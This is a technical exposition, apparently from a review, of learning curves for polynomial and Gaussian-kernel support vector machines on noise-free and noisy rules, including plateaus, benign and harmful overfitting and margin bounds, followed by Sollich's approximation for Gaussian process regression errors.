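Take the quadratic kernel and let α = n/d grow. The student's output on new inputs approaches a multiple of the linear part of the teacher's weighted sum, which has correlation √c with the whole sum. The error therefore levels off at

ε = (1/π) arccos √c.

This is 0.25 for c = 0.5, 0.10 for c = 0.9 and 0.40 for c = 0.1. More examples barely help until their number is comparable to d².

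The error approaches the plateau as 1/α. While the student learns the linear part, the teacher's quadratic part acts like noise added to the weighted sum, so the angle θ between student and teacher shrinks only as α^(−1/2). But the error is now (1/π) arccos(√c cos θ), which for small θ exceeds the plateau by an amount proportional to θ², and hence to 1/α.

A purely linear machine does worse on this task, although the quadratic machine's extra weights contain no information about the teacher at this stage. The linear machine cannot fit the data beyond a critical load α_c, which satisfies

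π/α_c = arctan(π/(α_c c)).

For c = 0.5 this gives 2.7 examples per dimension. The quadratic machine can accommodate the misfits with its quadratic weights, so it still finds a solution and its linear part keeps improving.

Maximising the margin also lowers the plateau. Yoon and Oh found similar steps for Gibbs learning, and Risau-Gusman and Gordon, in *Understanding stepwise generalization of Support Vector Machines*, reproduce them with a perceptron whose inputs have a small variance in most directions. In their model the Gibbs plateau is (1/π) arccos c, or 0.33 for c = 0.5. A random student's quadratic part is as large as the teacher's but unrelated to it, so it disturbs the student's answer to every new input. But the maximum-margin student's quadratic output on new inputs vanishes in the limit.

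### Higher degrees and capacity

A kernel of degree z has z − 1 plateaus. After the machine has learnt all degrees below l, the error is

ε = (1/π) arccos √(g_1 + … + g_(l−1)).

For a cubic kernel with equal shares, k(u) = (u + u² + u³)/3, the stages look like this:

| Degree being learnt | Number of modes at d = 100 | Error at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.20 |
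| 3 | 161,700 | 0 |

On the highest scale, n = αd^z, no unlearnt part remains and the error falls as

ε ≈ 0.5005/(z! α).

This is the same law as for the maximum-margin perceptron. The machine has about d^z/z! weights of the highest degree, so z!α is the number of examples per weight. A quadratic machine with d = 200 reaches an error of 1% after about a million examples.

The capacity for random labels follows from the same function. With no teacher, R = 0, and at capacity the student's weights diverge. For large q, the terms in 1/χ are αq/(4χ) from the examples and −q/(2 z! χ) from the weights, which cancel at α = 2/z!. The machine can therefore fit about 2d^z/z! random labels, or two per weight, in agreement with Cover's counting argument for polynomial surfaces. For the quadratic machine with d = 200, this is 40,000 labels. Because the machine can fit any labelling of its first thousand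 examples, a bound based on capacity alone would give no guarantee at that sample size, even though the machine is already learning the linear part of the rule.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the quadratic curves with simulations at c = 0.5. They did 50 runs with d = 201 on the linear scale and 40 runs with d = 20 on the quadratic scale, where a larger d would have required far more examples.

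### A quadratic machine on a linear rule

When the teacher is linear, all the quadratic weights are superfluous. The quadratic machine still learns the rule on the scale n = αd, but its error falls as α^(−2/3), whereas a linear machine's falls as 1/α. Higher-degree machines have the same exponent as the quadratic one. The extra weights thus cause only weak over-fitting, and Dietrich and colleagues explain why with a short argument.

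Let u_μ = y_μ B·x_μ/√d be the teacher's weighted sum on example μ multiplied by its label. It is never negative, and it is small for examples near the teacher's boundary. After many examples the student's linear part points almost exactly along the teacher, so its linear output multiplied by the label is v_μ ≈ s u_μ, with a slope s still to be found. A support vector must have a total output of exactly 1, to which its own quadratic correction contributes (1 − c)a_μ. Hence

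a_μ = (1 − v_μ)₊ / (1 − c),

and the support vectors are the examples with u_μ < 1/s. But the student's weights are themselves a sum over support vectors, and projecting that sum onto the teacher gives a condition on s:

s = (cα/(1 − c)) ∫ p(u) u (1 − su) du, with u running from 0 to 1/s,

where p is the density of u. For large s the integral covers only a narrow range in which p(u) ≈ p(0), and it equals p(0)/(6s²). The result is

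s³ = c p(0) α / (6(1 − c)).

So the slope grows as α^(1/3), and the fraction of support vectors, p(0)/s, falls as α^(−1/3). For c = 0.5 the fraction is about 1.56 α^(−1/3), which is still a third of all examples at α = 100. When α is small, nearly every example is a support vector with nearly the same coefficient, and the machine adds up its labelled examples, as in Hebb's learning rule.

The same picture gives the exponent of the error. The number of support vectors per dimension grows as α^(2/3). Their random contributions perpendicular to the teacher average out, leaving each perpendicular weight of order α^(−1/3), while the component along the teacher grows as α^(1/3). The angle between student and teacher, and hence the error, scales as the ratio of the two, α^(−2/3). Vapnik's bound on the error by the fraction of support vectors holds, but it decays only as α^(−1/3), with half the true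 exponent.

Working out the constants for c = 0.5 gives the quadratic machine an error of about 0.29 α^(−2/3). It needs about 155 examples per dimension to reach 1% error, and the linear machine needs 50. The quadratic machine therefore needs only about three times as many examples, despite having thousands of useless weights.

The error is higher in finite dimension because the quadratic output on a new input is small but not zero. For c = 0.5, by the same argument, its standard deviation is about 2/√d times that of the linear output, which causes an error of about 0.6/√d even when the linear part is perfect. At d = 201 this is 4.5%, so the α^(−2/3) law describes such a machine only while its error is well above that level. Dietrich and colleagues examined the effect at α = 10 by plotting the error against 1/√d.

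The exponent 2/3 also appears in a machine without quadratic features. A soft-margin classifier lets examples violate the margin and adds a penalty to ½|w|², equal to C times the sum of the violations or of their squares. Risau-Gusman and Gordon (2002) find in *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers* that a linear machine of this kind, trained on a linear rule at fixed C, has an error proportional to C^(−1/6) α^(−2/3). They note the agreement with the quadratic machine in *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers*. The exponents agree because, on the linear scale, the quadratic part of the kernel matrix only adds 1 − c to the diagonal, which is equivalent to penalising squared violations with C = c/(2(1 − c)).

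With squared violations and the best C at each load, the soft-margin error is 0.449/α, lower than the hard-margin value of 0.5005/α and close to the Bayes-optimal 0.442/α. Given the equivalence above, a quadratic machine learning a linear rule should improve in the same way if its linear share c is tuned as the data grow, so the slow α^(−2/3) decay results from keeping the kernel fixed.

### A gap at the boundary

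The density p(0) of inputs at the teacher's boundary controls how many examples become support vectors, so Dietrich and colleagues also studied the case where this density is zero. They removed all inputs for which the teacher's weighted sum lies between −γ and γ, and trained a quadratic machine on a quadratic teacher.

On the linear scale little changes. The error is lower, but it still approaches a plateau as 1/α. On the scale n = αd², the 1/α law gives way to a much faster decay,

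ε ∼ α^(−3) exp(−ĉ(γ) α²),

where ĉ(γ) is a constant that depends on the gap. The form makes sense geometrically. A student at a small angle θ to the teacher errs on an input only if its deviation from the teacher, of typical size θ, exceeds the input's distance from the boundary, which is now at least γ. For Gaussian deviations this has a probability of order θ³ exp(−γ²/2θ²), and an angle that shrinks as 1/α gives both the α^(−3) and the α² in the exponent.

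The assumption is strong. The example in their figure has γ = 1, and without the gap about two thirds of inputs would lie in the excluded region. Still, the result shows how much the asymptotic law depends on inputs close to the boundary, and a worst-case bound has to cover such inputs.

### Finite dimension

The sharp stages exist only for infinite d. Risau-Gusman and Gordon, in *Generalization properties of finite size polynomial Support Vector Machines*, developed a theory for machines of realistic size. They describe a quadratic machine by Δ, the number of distinct quadratic features per input component, and σ², the variance of each quadratic feature when the linear features have variance 1. For d = 50, Δ is 25.5. If each product of components carries a factor 1/√d, as in the kernel of Dietrich and colleagues with c = 0.5, σ² is 0.039. Risau-Gusman and Gordon then treat the machine as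 a perceptron with Gaussian inputs of two different variances, and take the thermodynamic limit with Δ and σ² fixed at these values.

The two limits differ in what happens to Δ. Dietrich and colleagues let it grow with d, so that the linear and quadratic scales end up infinitely far apart. With Δ fixed, both kinds of feature improve on the same scale, n = αd. Let R_u be the normalised overlap of student and teacher on the linear features and R_σ the overlap on the quadratic ones. They satisfy

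R_σ²/(1 − R_σ²) = (ρ/Δ) R_u²/(1 − R_u²),

where ρ is the ratio of the quadratic to the linear variance in the teacher's weighted sum. For ρ = 1 and infinite Δ, R_σ stays at zero until R_u reaches 1, which is the sharp stage. For Δ = 25.5, R_σ is already 0.52 when R_u is 0.95. The plateau becomes a bend between a fast and a slow decline. Taking Δ to infinity with σ²Δ = 1 recovers both regimes of Dietrich and colleagues, one at fixed α and the other at fixed α/(1 + Δ).

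Simulations at d = 50 agreed closely with this theory for teachers that were purely linear, purely quadratic or mixed. The theory has no fitted parameters, and it treats the quadratic features as independent although many triples of them are correlated. The agreement is good evidence that these correlations matter little for random inputs, but it may not extend to real data, whose input components are usually correlated.

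The factor 1/√d is essential. Buhot and Gordon had studied machines without it and found severe over-fitting. With k groups of d extra features each, the error on a linear rule falls as 0.5005(k + 1)/α, so every added group slows learning. Without the factor, the quadratic features have d times the total variance of the linear ones, and the linear share c is only 1/(d + 1). At d = 50, c is 0.02 and the plateau formula gives an error of 0.46, barely better than guessing. The kernel no longer favours simple rules, so the machine does not learn them first.

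Risau-Gusman and Gordon (2000), in *Hierarchical learning in polynomial Support Vector Machines*, ask for which teachers the scaling helps. The machine learns the linear features first if the quadratic part of the teacher's weighted sum has no more variance than the linear part. At d = 50 this holds for 47.5% of teachers drawn at random from the feature space, and for these the scaled machine has a much lower error than the unscaled one. For a purely quadratic teacher the unscaled machine is slightly better, because the linear features then only add noise. Risau-Gusman and Gordon therefore recommend the scaled features when nothing is known about the rule.

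For very large training sets at fixed Δ, the error of every quadratic machine in their theory approaches 0.5005(1 + Δ)/α, whatever the scaling or the teacher. This holds even when the teacher is a linear rule, in which case the error at d = 50 is 26.5 times that of a linear machine.

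## Support vector machines learning noisy rules

A quadratic machine learns a noise-free linear rule more slowly than a perceptron does, because its extra features are irrelevant to the rule. When the labels are noisy, the perceptron can no longer fit every example once there are more than a few per dimension, while a machine with features of higher degree than the rule still can. Opper and Urbanczik showed in *Asymptotic Universality for Learning Curves of Support Vector Machines* that the error of such a machine falls to the lowest value the noise allows, even though the machine reproduces every wrong label in its training set. At large loads, the learning curve depends only on the rule and the noise, not on the kernel.

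### The model

The inputs have d independent components with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher is a polynomial t(x) of degree L, scaled to variance 1. In high dimension, the values of a typical polynomial are Gaussian. An input with t(x) = u receives the label +1 with probability p(u) and −1 otherwise. We assume the noise is symmetric between the two classes, so that p(−u) = 1 − p(u), to keep the formulas short.

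The theory requires p(u) > ½ for every positive u. The correct label is then always more likely than the wrong one, despite the noise, so sign(t(x)) is the best possible prediction. No learner can have an error below that prediction's error, ε_min. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1/16 to t before taking the sign gives ε_min = (1/π) arctan ¼, or 7.8%. If the noise instead flips each label with a fixed probability, ε_min equals that probability.

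The student is a hard-margin machine with a polynomial kernel k(x·x′/d) whose degree K must exceed L. As before, g_j is the share of the kernel from degree j, and g_> is the total share from degrees above L. The load α = n/N_L is the number of examples per highest-degree coefficient of the rule, where N_L ≈ d^L/L! is the number of products of degree L. At fixed α, the number of examples n grows as d^L.

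### The order parameters

The replica calculation again leaves three numbers. The correlation between the student's output and t(x) on new inputs is r, the variance of the student's output is q, and χ measures how strongly an example's coefficient affects its own output, now in units of g_>. Their values make the following function stationary:

−(α/χ) ⟨p(u)(1 − √q z)₊²⟩ + (q/2) [1/(χ − 1) − ω] [1 − r²/(1 − (χ − 1)ωT)], with z = ru + √(1 − r²) v.

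Here u and v are independent standard Gaussian variables, and T is the share of the teacher's variance that comes from its degree-L terms. The kernel enters only through the ratio ω = g_>/g_L. The generalisation error, measured against noisy test labels, is

ε = 2⟨p(u) Θ(−z)⟩,

where Θ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise. At r = 1 it equals ε_min.

For large α the solution simplifies to

r ≈ 1 − V/(2s²f²α).

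All three constants come from the teacher and the noise. The constant s is the slope that minimises the average of (1 − slope·y·t)₊² over inputs and noisy labels, where t is the teacher's output and y is the noisy label. V is the minimum, and f is the fraction of examples with s·y·t < 1. (Opper and Urbanczik write the coefficient as A/4B², with A = V/2s² and B = f/2.) For Gaussian noise of variance 1/16, s = 2.31, V = 0.224 and f = 0.337, so r ≈ 1 − 0.184/α, and the ratio ω no longer appears.

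### How the higher degrees absorb the noise

The same mechanism lets a quadratic machine fit its examples on the linear scale. In the kernel matrix, the parts above degree L nearly vanish for two different inputs but add up to g_> for an input paired with itself. They therefore add g_> a_μ to the output on training example μ, and this correction has almost no effect on other inputs.

Let v_μ be the output of the low-degree part on example μ, multiplied by the label. A support vector must reach a total of exactly 1, so a_μ = (1 − v_μ)₊/g_>. The weights above degree L have a squared length of g_> Σ a_μ², and the machine therefore minimises

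½|w_low|² + (1/2g_>) Σ_μ (1 − v_μ)₊²,

where w_low contains the weights up to degree L. The equivalence between a quadratic machine and a soft-margin perceptron thus extends to higher degrees. A hard-margin machine with a rich kernel is, in effect, a soft-margin machine that has only the low-degree features and pays for squared violations.

The sum over examples grows with n, while the first term involves only about N_L weights, so the sum dominates at large α. The factor 1/2g_> then multiplies the whole cost function without moving its minimum, so the kernel drops out. This leaves an ordinary statistical fit of N_L coefficients to n noisy examples, whose direction has a squared error proportional to N_L/n = 1/α. V measures the scatter in this fit and f its curvature.

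Minimising |w|² also explains why the machine does not memorise everything. A correction specific to one example increases |w|² and helps fit only that example, whereas a low-degree coefficient helps fit all the examples at once. Wherever the labels follow the polynomial, fitting them with low-degree coefficients therefore adds less to |w|². Opper and Urbanczik point out that a hyperplane picked arbitrarily from those that fit the data is not biased towards low-degree fits and needs far more examples.

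*Support vector machines learning noisy polynomial rules* (2001), a companion paper by the same physicists, also finds that the rule alone determines both the scale and the asymptote of the learning curve.

### Why the type of noise sets the rate

The angle θ between student and teacher shrinks as α^(−1/2), since r ≈ 1 − θ²/2. The error remaining above ε_min depends on the labels near the teacher's boundary, because a student at a small angle classifies inputs differently from the teacher only there.

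With Gaussian noise added to t, the disagreements occur on a fraction of inputs proportional to θ. On those inputs the correct label is only slightly more likely than the wrong one, by an amount also proportional to θ. The excess error is therefore of order θ², or 1/α.

Random flips cause a larger excess error. The probability that a label is correct stays the same up to the boundary, so every disagreement with the true rule adds the same amount to the error, and the excess is of order θ, or α^(−1/2).

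Binary noise adds +b or −b to the teacher's output t with equal probability. Inputs with |t| < b then have completely random labels, so disagreeing with the teacher there does not increase the student's error. The student loses accuracy only where its output deviates from the teacher's by more than b, which has a probability of order exp(−b²/2θ²). Since θ² is proportional to 1/α, the excess error falls exponentially in α. A gap in the input distribution speeds up noise-free learning for the same reason.

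The constants follow from V, s and f. In each row below, the noise has been set to give the same floor of 7.8%.

| Noise | Excess error at large α | Excess at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% of labels flipped | 0.28/√α | 4.0 percentage points |
| Gaussian, variance 1/16 | 0.23/α | 0.5 percentage points |
| Binary, b ≈ 0.2 | exponential | 0.01 percentage points |

For Gaussian noise, the hard-margin machine is nearly optimal. Its excess error is 0.234/α, about 2% above the lowest possible value of 0.229/α, which follows from the Fisher information of the examples. For flipped labels, it does much worse than the Bayes-optimal learner, whose error approaches its floor as 1/α. The promise of optimal generalisation therefore applies to the limit that the error reaches, and the speed of approach can be far from optimal.

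### Gaussian and other distance kernels

The argument about the kernel matrix suggests that the kernel need not be a polynomial. Any smooth function k(x·x′/d) is evaluated only at 1, when an input is paired with itself, and very close to 0, when the inputs are different. Opper and Urbanczik replace k by a polynomial that has the same value at 1 and the same Taylor series at 0 up to degree K. With high probability, x·x′/d is below d^(−1/3) for every pair of different inputs, so each entry of the kernel matrix changes by at most about d^(−K/3). The coefficients a_μ sum to order n, or d^L, so the change in any output vanishes if K > 3L. The shares g_1, …, g_L are then the Taylor coefficients of k.

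Radial basis function kernels, which depend on the distance |x − x′|, need one more step unless all inputs have the same length. The lengths of Gaussian inputs vary by a relative amount of order d^(−1/2), as large as the inner products themselves. But the Gaussian kernel factorises:

exp(−|x − x′|²/2d) = exp(−|x|²/2d) · exp(x·x′/d) · exp(−|x′|²/2d).

The Gaussian kernel's features are those of the inner-product kernel exp(x·x′/d), multiplied by a factor that depends on the input's length and is nearly the same for every input. Ignoring the variation in length therefore hardly changes an output of order 1. Every kernel that depends only on distance and is valid in all dimensions is a positive mixture of Gaussians. Opper and Urbanczik did the calculation for finite mixtures and expect the same result for infinite ones, though they did not prove that the limits can be exchanged in that case.

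### Simulations

Opper and Urbanczik tested a linear rule with Gaussian noise of variance 1/16 at d = 600. The perceptron can fit such data only up to α ≈ 7.5, which matches Gardner's formula for this noise. The radial basis function machines could fit the data at every α tested, up to about 20, and their errors followed the theory closely.

The kernel made little difference even at small loads. A Gaussian kernel exp(−(2/3)|x − x′|²/d) has ω = 1.10, and one with 1/20 in place of 2/3 has ω = 0.05, yet their learning curves were nearly the same. The simulations also included the kernel exp(−c|x − x′|/√d), which has a kink at zero distance. For c ≈ 0.065 its ω is also 1.10, so the theory predicts the same learning curve as for the first Gaussian kernel. This is a strong test of the claim that the ratio ω summarises the kernel, because the two kernels have little else in common.

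A second experiment used a purely quadratic rule at d = 90, where one unit of α is 4,095 examples. With the Gaussian kernel, the error again had a floor of 7.8%, which it approached as 1/α for Gaussian noise and exponentially for binary noise. These results support the theory at realistic dimensions, although the inputs had independent Gaussian components, as the theory assumes.

### The argument over margins

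When a support vector machine learns a noisy rule, its test error becomes optimal even though it stays above the training error. The training error is zero at every load, while the test error approaches 7.8% in the example above. This does not fit a standard argument for large margins, in which a large margin reduces the classifier's effective VC dimension, a small VC dimension brings training and test error close together, and a low training error then guarantees a low test error.

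Bounds built on the margin are uninformative here. *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) proves that, for any distribution, including noisy ones, a hard-margin machine that fits its n examples has, with high probability, an error at most of order R²|w|²/n, where R is the length of the longest feature vector. But private corrections make |w|² grow in proportion to n, since the formulas above give |w|²/n → V/g_>. This limit is 0.58 for the first Gaussian kernel in the simulations, so the bound never falls below 0.58 times its constant, and the proof gives a value just under 648 for that constant. Vapnik's leave-one-out bound, the fraction of support vectors, is tighter but still tends to f, or 34%.

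The same difficulty appears outside the high-dimensional limit. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) proves that the norm of a Gaussian-kernel classifier that overfits noisy labels grows nearly exponentially with the amount of data. Most existing generalisation bounds depend on the norm at most polynomially and therefore diverge as the data grows. In the paper's experiments, however, such classifiers remained nearly optimal even after extra label noise was added.

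The margin still matters in Opper and Urbanczik's theory, but for a different reason. Maximising it makes the machine fit as much of the data as possible with a low-degree polynomial. The classical account also still holds for this low-degree part alone, without the corrections for individual examples. Its training error converges to its test error because it is a soft-margin machine with a limited number of weights.

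### Soft margins

The usual way to handle noise is a soft margin, which allows violations but penalises them by C times their sum (k = 1) or the sum of their squares (k = 2). Steinwart (2001), in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency of Support Vector Machines*, proved that soft-margin machines with sufficiently rich kernels reach the optimal error on a large class of problems, including some noisy ones, if C is chosen well. The proof does not require the dimension to grow, so its guarantee is much broader than that of the hard-margin result.

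Risau-Gusman and Gordon calculated learning curves for soft-margin perceptrons. On noisy or otherwise unlearnable rules, the training and test errors approach the same limit, as classical theory predicts. They approach it at the rates given above, α^(−1/2) for flipped labels and 1/α for Gaussian noise, and at large loads C does not affect the leading term. The equivalence with the nonlinear machine explains both facts. Tuning C therefore helps mainly at moderate loads.

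A tuned soft margin also helps on a noise-free linear rule. With k = 2 it beats the hard margin, and its error exceeds the Bayes-optimal one by at most 1.7% at any load. With k = 1 the gain is smaller, and the error is 0.488/α. The improvement comes with a small number of training errors. According to Risau-Gusman and Gordon, the Bayes-optimal hyperplane has training examples at every distance, however small, while the hard-margin hyperplane has none closer than the margin. Allowing some violations brings the solution closer to the Bayesian one. In practice the gain depends on estimating C, since its best value cannot be found from the training examples alone.

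Which penalty works better depends on where the errors lie. The squared penalty (k = 2) does better with Gaussian noise, which changes labels mainly near the boundary. Random flips also change labels far from the boundary, and squaring those violations lets a few distant examples rotate the hyperplane. The linear penalty (k = 1) therefore does better with random flips, as Risau-Gusman and Gordon confirmed in simulations at d = 100. A hard-margin machine with a nonlinear kernel can only use the squared penalty, which is one reason it handles flipped labels less well.

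Soft margins fail, however, when the unlearnable part of a rule systematically misleads the student. In the reversed-wedge rule, the label is the sign of the teacher's weighted sum v, but inverted where |v| < δ. For δ = 1, a linear soft-margin machine starts with an error slightly below 50%, but the error rises to 68% as the machine sees more examples and aligns with the teacher. It aligns because the inputs outside the wedge, though fewer, are farther from the boundary v = 0 and dominate the penalty. The theory of Opper and Urbanczik excludes such cases by requiring p(u) > ½.

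### Benign over-fitting

Statisticians now call over-fitting benign if the fit reproduces noisy training labels exactly but its test error still approaches the best possible value. The 2001 calculation was an early example for classifiers. Much of the later work gives rigorous proofs, usually for a simpler model in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, prove that benign over-fitting can occur in maximum-margin linear classifiers trained with randomly flipped labels. Earlier proofs for noisy labels required nearly Gaussian inputs and weakly separated classes. Their proof needs only mild conditions on the moments of the inputs and also covers strongly separated classes. When there are many more dimensions than examples, the deviations of different examples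 from their class centres are nearly orthogonal, so the classifier can fit one wrong label with little effect on the rest. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the result to hyperplanes that need not pass through the origin. The offset acts like an extra feature shared by all examples, which makes them less orthogonal. This adds a requirement that is strictest when labels are noisy. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the threshold for benign over-fitting stays the same.

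*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) gives a more general condition, based on the spectrum. It shows that the minimum-norm fit of binary labels can tolerate a small constant rate of flips if the inputs have few strong directions compared with n and a long tail of weak ones, whose eigenvalues add up to much more than n times the largest of them. The kernels of Opper and Urbanczik have this kind of spectrum. There are about n/α modes up to degree L, and the eigenvalues of the higher modes add up to g_>, while n times the largest of those eigenvalues is of order 1/d.

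That result is about fitting labels of ±1 exactly, which a support vector machine does only if every training example is a support vector. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which this happens for kernel machines, then uses results on regression to bound the classifier's error. In the regime of Opper and Urbanczik, a finite fraction of examples lies beyond the margin, so the support vector machine differs from the interpolating solution. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) also identifies high-dimensional cases in which the classification error becomes optimal while the regression error does not. This can happen because only the sign of a classifier's output matters, so its scale can be wrong as long as its direction is right.

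*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2001 theory. A linear teacher labels most examples, and the rest receive random labels, which represent facts the machine should memorise. For learning the rule, this is equivalent to flipping the teacher's labels on half of the randomly labelled examples. In the paper's replica calculation, every nonlinear kernel can memorise all the facts at any load, and the kernel again enters only through the ratio ω.

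For squared-error fitting, the error on the rule provably falls as α^(−1/2), with a constant that does not depend on the kernel or the ridge. When 20% of labels are random, and hence 10% are wrong, the error is 0.384/√α, close to the 0.376/√α given by the hard-margin formula. Farné and colleagues conjecture, from numerical solutions, that no choice of kernel or regularisation gives a support vector machine a better exponent. The Bayes-optimal error is about 0.92/α. At α = 100, both methods get the rule wrong on almost 4% of inputs, compared with 0.9% for the optimal learner.

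They also measure how much memorising the training labels raises the error on the rule. Squared-error fitting can memorise the labels perfectly without raising this error, provided that ω has one particular value, 1.45 for 20% random labels. The private corrections then act as the optimal ridge penalty. For support vector machines, no kernel achieves both perfect memorisation and the lowest error on the rule. Allowing some training errors always reduces the best achievable error, which agrees with the soft-margin results.

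### Low dimension

Everything above depends on the inputs being nearly orthogonal. At d = 600 and α = 20 there are 12,000 examples, and the largest value of x·x′/d between a new input and any of them is about 0.16, so a correction at one example hardly changes the output at the new input. By contrast, when 10,000 examples are spread over a unit square, a new input is about 0.005 from its nearest neighbour. A smooth kernel has almost the same value at that distance as at the example itself, so a correction for a wrong label also changes the outputs nearby.

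*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers functions that fit noisy data exactly and are nearly as smooth as possible, where smoothness means small derivatives up to some order. For a fixed dimension d and a certain range of such orders, it proves that the excess error stays above a positive constant however large the number of examples, n. This happens because neighbouring examples are about n^(−1/d) apart, and a smooth function that is wrong at one of them stays wrong over a region of comparable width. Each region has a volume of order 1/n, and the number of noisy examples is proportional to n, so together the regions cover a fixed share of the input space.

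Their theorem concerns losses that vanish only when the prediction equals the label, so it does not directly cover the hard-margin condition, which a prediction beyond the margin also satisfies. Results for kernel regression are similar. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) showed that exact fits without a ridge are inconsistent for a broad set of kernels. They also cite an exception, in which a suitably chosen bandwidth makes the exact fit consistent.

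Harmful over-fitting can still be mild. With unlimited data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example has at most twice the optimal error. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, it gets 18% of noisy test labels wrong, because it errs when either the copied label or the test label, but not both, has been flipped. Statisticians call such over-fitting tempered, as opposed to catastrophic over-fitting, which makes the fit useless.

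Images have many components, but these are strongly correlated, so neither extreme describes them well. Farné and colleagues trained kernel machines to separate cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 components each. Randomly labelled pictures of cars made up 20% of the training set. With squared-error fitting, the best kernel for memorising every label was narrower than the best one for learning the rule alone. Support vector machines showed the same qualitative trade-off. The theory for independent Gaussian inputs predicted the general form of this trade-off but not the size of the errors, which depends on more properties of the kernel than the ratio ω.

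## Gaussian process regression when the prior is correct

The results on support vector machines relied on inputs of very high dimension. For Gaussian process regression, a single formula approximately predicts the learning curve in any dimension. Sollich derived it in *Learning curves for Gaussian processes* (1999), and Sollich and Halees tested it more widely and worked out its limits in 2002. The replica method, covered in the next section, leads to the same formula.

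The teacher is a random function drawn from the student's prior, and the student uses the true noise variance σ². The error is then the posterior variance, averaged over test inputs and training sets. Williams and Vivarelli (1998) point out in *Upper and lower bounds on the learning curve for Gaussian processes* that an extra example never raises the posterior variance at any input, so more data cannot increase this error.

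### The exact error for one training set

Write the teacher as f(x) = Σ_i f_i φ_i(x). The prior makes the coefficients f_i independent Gaussians with variances λ_i, so the student's task is a linear regression for these coefficients. Let ψ(x) be the vector of all mode values φ_i(x) at an input, **Ψ** the matrix whose n rows are these vectors for the training inputs, and **Λ** the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Before any data, the inverse covariance matrix of the coefficients is **Λ**⁻¹, and the examples add σ⁻²**Ψ**ᵀ**Ψ** to it. The posterior covariance matrix is therefore

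**G** = (**Λ**⁻¹ + σ⁻²**Ψ**ᵀ**Ψ**)⁻¹.

The posterior variance at an input x is ψ(x)ᵀ**G**ψ(x). Because the modes are orthonormal, averaging this over test inputs leaves only the diagonal elements of **G**, and the error for the training set is

ε = tr (**Λ**⁻¹ + σ⁻²**Ψ**ᵀ**Ψ**)⁻¹.

This expression is exact. If the kernel has only one mode, the constant function, it gives λσ²/(σ² + nλ), the error when estimating a constant from n noisy measurements and a prior. With more modes, **Ψ**ᵀ**Ψ** has random off-diagonal elements, because modes that are orthogonal over the whole input distribution are not quite orthogonal on a finite sample. The learning curve is the average of tr **G** over training sets, which is hard to calculate because **G** is the inverse of a random matrix.

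### Adding one example

Sollich starts from what happens when the student receives one more example. If ψ is the vector of mode values at the new input, **G** changes by

−**G**ψψᵀ**G** / (σ² + ψᵀ**G**ψ),

so the error falls by ψᵀ**G**²ψ/(σ² + ψᵀ**G**ψ). The denominator is the variance of the new output as the student sees it before the measurement, made up of the noise and the student's uncertainty about f at that input.

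Consider an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prior with covariance exp(−|x − x′|/l) on the unit interval, with l = 0.01 and σ² = 0.05. The first example lowers the error by an average of Σ_i λ_i²/(1 + σ²) ≈ l/1.05, from 1 to 0.9905. Williams and Vivarelli note that the next few examples usually land far from the first and from each other. Each lowers the error by about the same amount, so the learning curve begins as a straight line.

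To go further, Sollich makes two approximations. The first is to average the numerator and the denominator separately over the new input and the earlier ones. The average of ψψᵀ is the identity matrix, so the drop becomes ⟨tr **G**²⟩/(σ² + ε). The second is to treat n as a continuous variable, which gives

dε/dn = −⟨tr **G**²⟩/(σ² + ε).

The equation still contains the unknown ⟨tr **G**²⟩. Replacing it by the trace of ⟨**G**⟩² closes the equation and gives what Sollich calls the upper continuous approximation, but this can cause a serious error. Suppose there are N modes with eigenvalue 1/N, and N/2 noise-free examples. The examples determine the coefficients exactly along half of the directions and give no information about the other half, so the posterior variance along a direction is either 0 or 1/N. The mean of its square is 1/(2N²), while the square of its mean is 1/(4N²). The approximation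 therefore predicts learning at half the true speed.

A small trick keeps this spread. Add an offset v to the inverse covariance, **G** = (vI + **Λ**⁻¹ + σ⁻²**Ψ**ᵀ**Ψ**)⁻¹, and set it back to zero at the end. The derivative of ε with respect to v is exactly −⟨tr **G**²⟩, so

∂ε/∂n = [1/(σ² + ε)] ∂ε/∂v.

According to this equation, ε stays constant if v falls by 1/(σ² + ε) for every example added. One can therefore trade all n examples for an offset of v = n/(σ² + ε). With no examples left, the error is simply Σ_i 1/(1/λ_i + v), and the result is

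ε = Σ_i [1/λ_i + n/(σ² + ε)]⁻¹.

The error ε appears on both sides of the equation, but a computer can solve it quickly for given eigenvalues. In this formula, each example gives a measurement of every mode's coefficient with noise variance σ² + ε. What the student has not yet learned about the teacher acts as extra noise, which shrinks as the student learns.

### An example with equal eigenvalues, and the bounds

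Let all N modes have eigenvalue 1/N, and let the load α = n/N be the number of examples per mode. The formula becomes ε = (σ² + ε)/(σ² + ε + α). Its solution is the same as Krogh and Hertz's result for linear regression with the best ridge parameter. The kernel in that problem has this spectrum, and the result is exact for large d. For σ² = 0.05, the error is 0.54 at α = 0.5, 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.046 at α = 2.

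Several bounds were available for comparison. Opper and Vivarelli, in *General Bounds on Bayes Errors for Regression with Gaussian Processes*, proved that

ε ≥ Σ_i [1/λ_i + n/σ²]⁻¹.

This value comes from replacing **Ψ**ᵀ**Ψ** with its average, n times the identity. It is a lower bound because the inverse is a convex function, so averaging after inverting gives at least as much as inverting the average. For the numbers 1 and 3, the average inverse is 0.67 and the inverse of the average is 0.5. Their proof uses an inequality that Rudolf Peierls published in 1938 for quantum statistical mechanics, and they credit Sollich with conjecturing the result. The same expression is an upper bound on the training error, defined as the posterior variance averaged over the training inputs. It is therefore accurate once the two errors are close, but it is useless with few examples and little noise, because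 it goes to zero as σ² does, however small n is.

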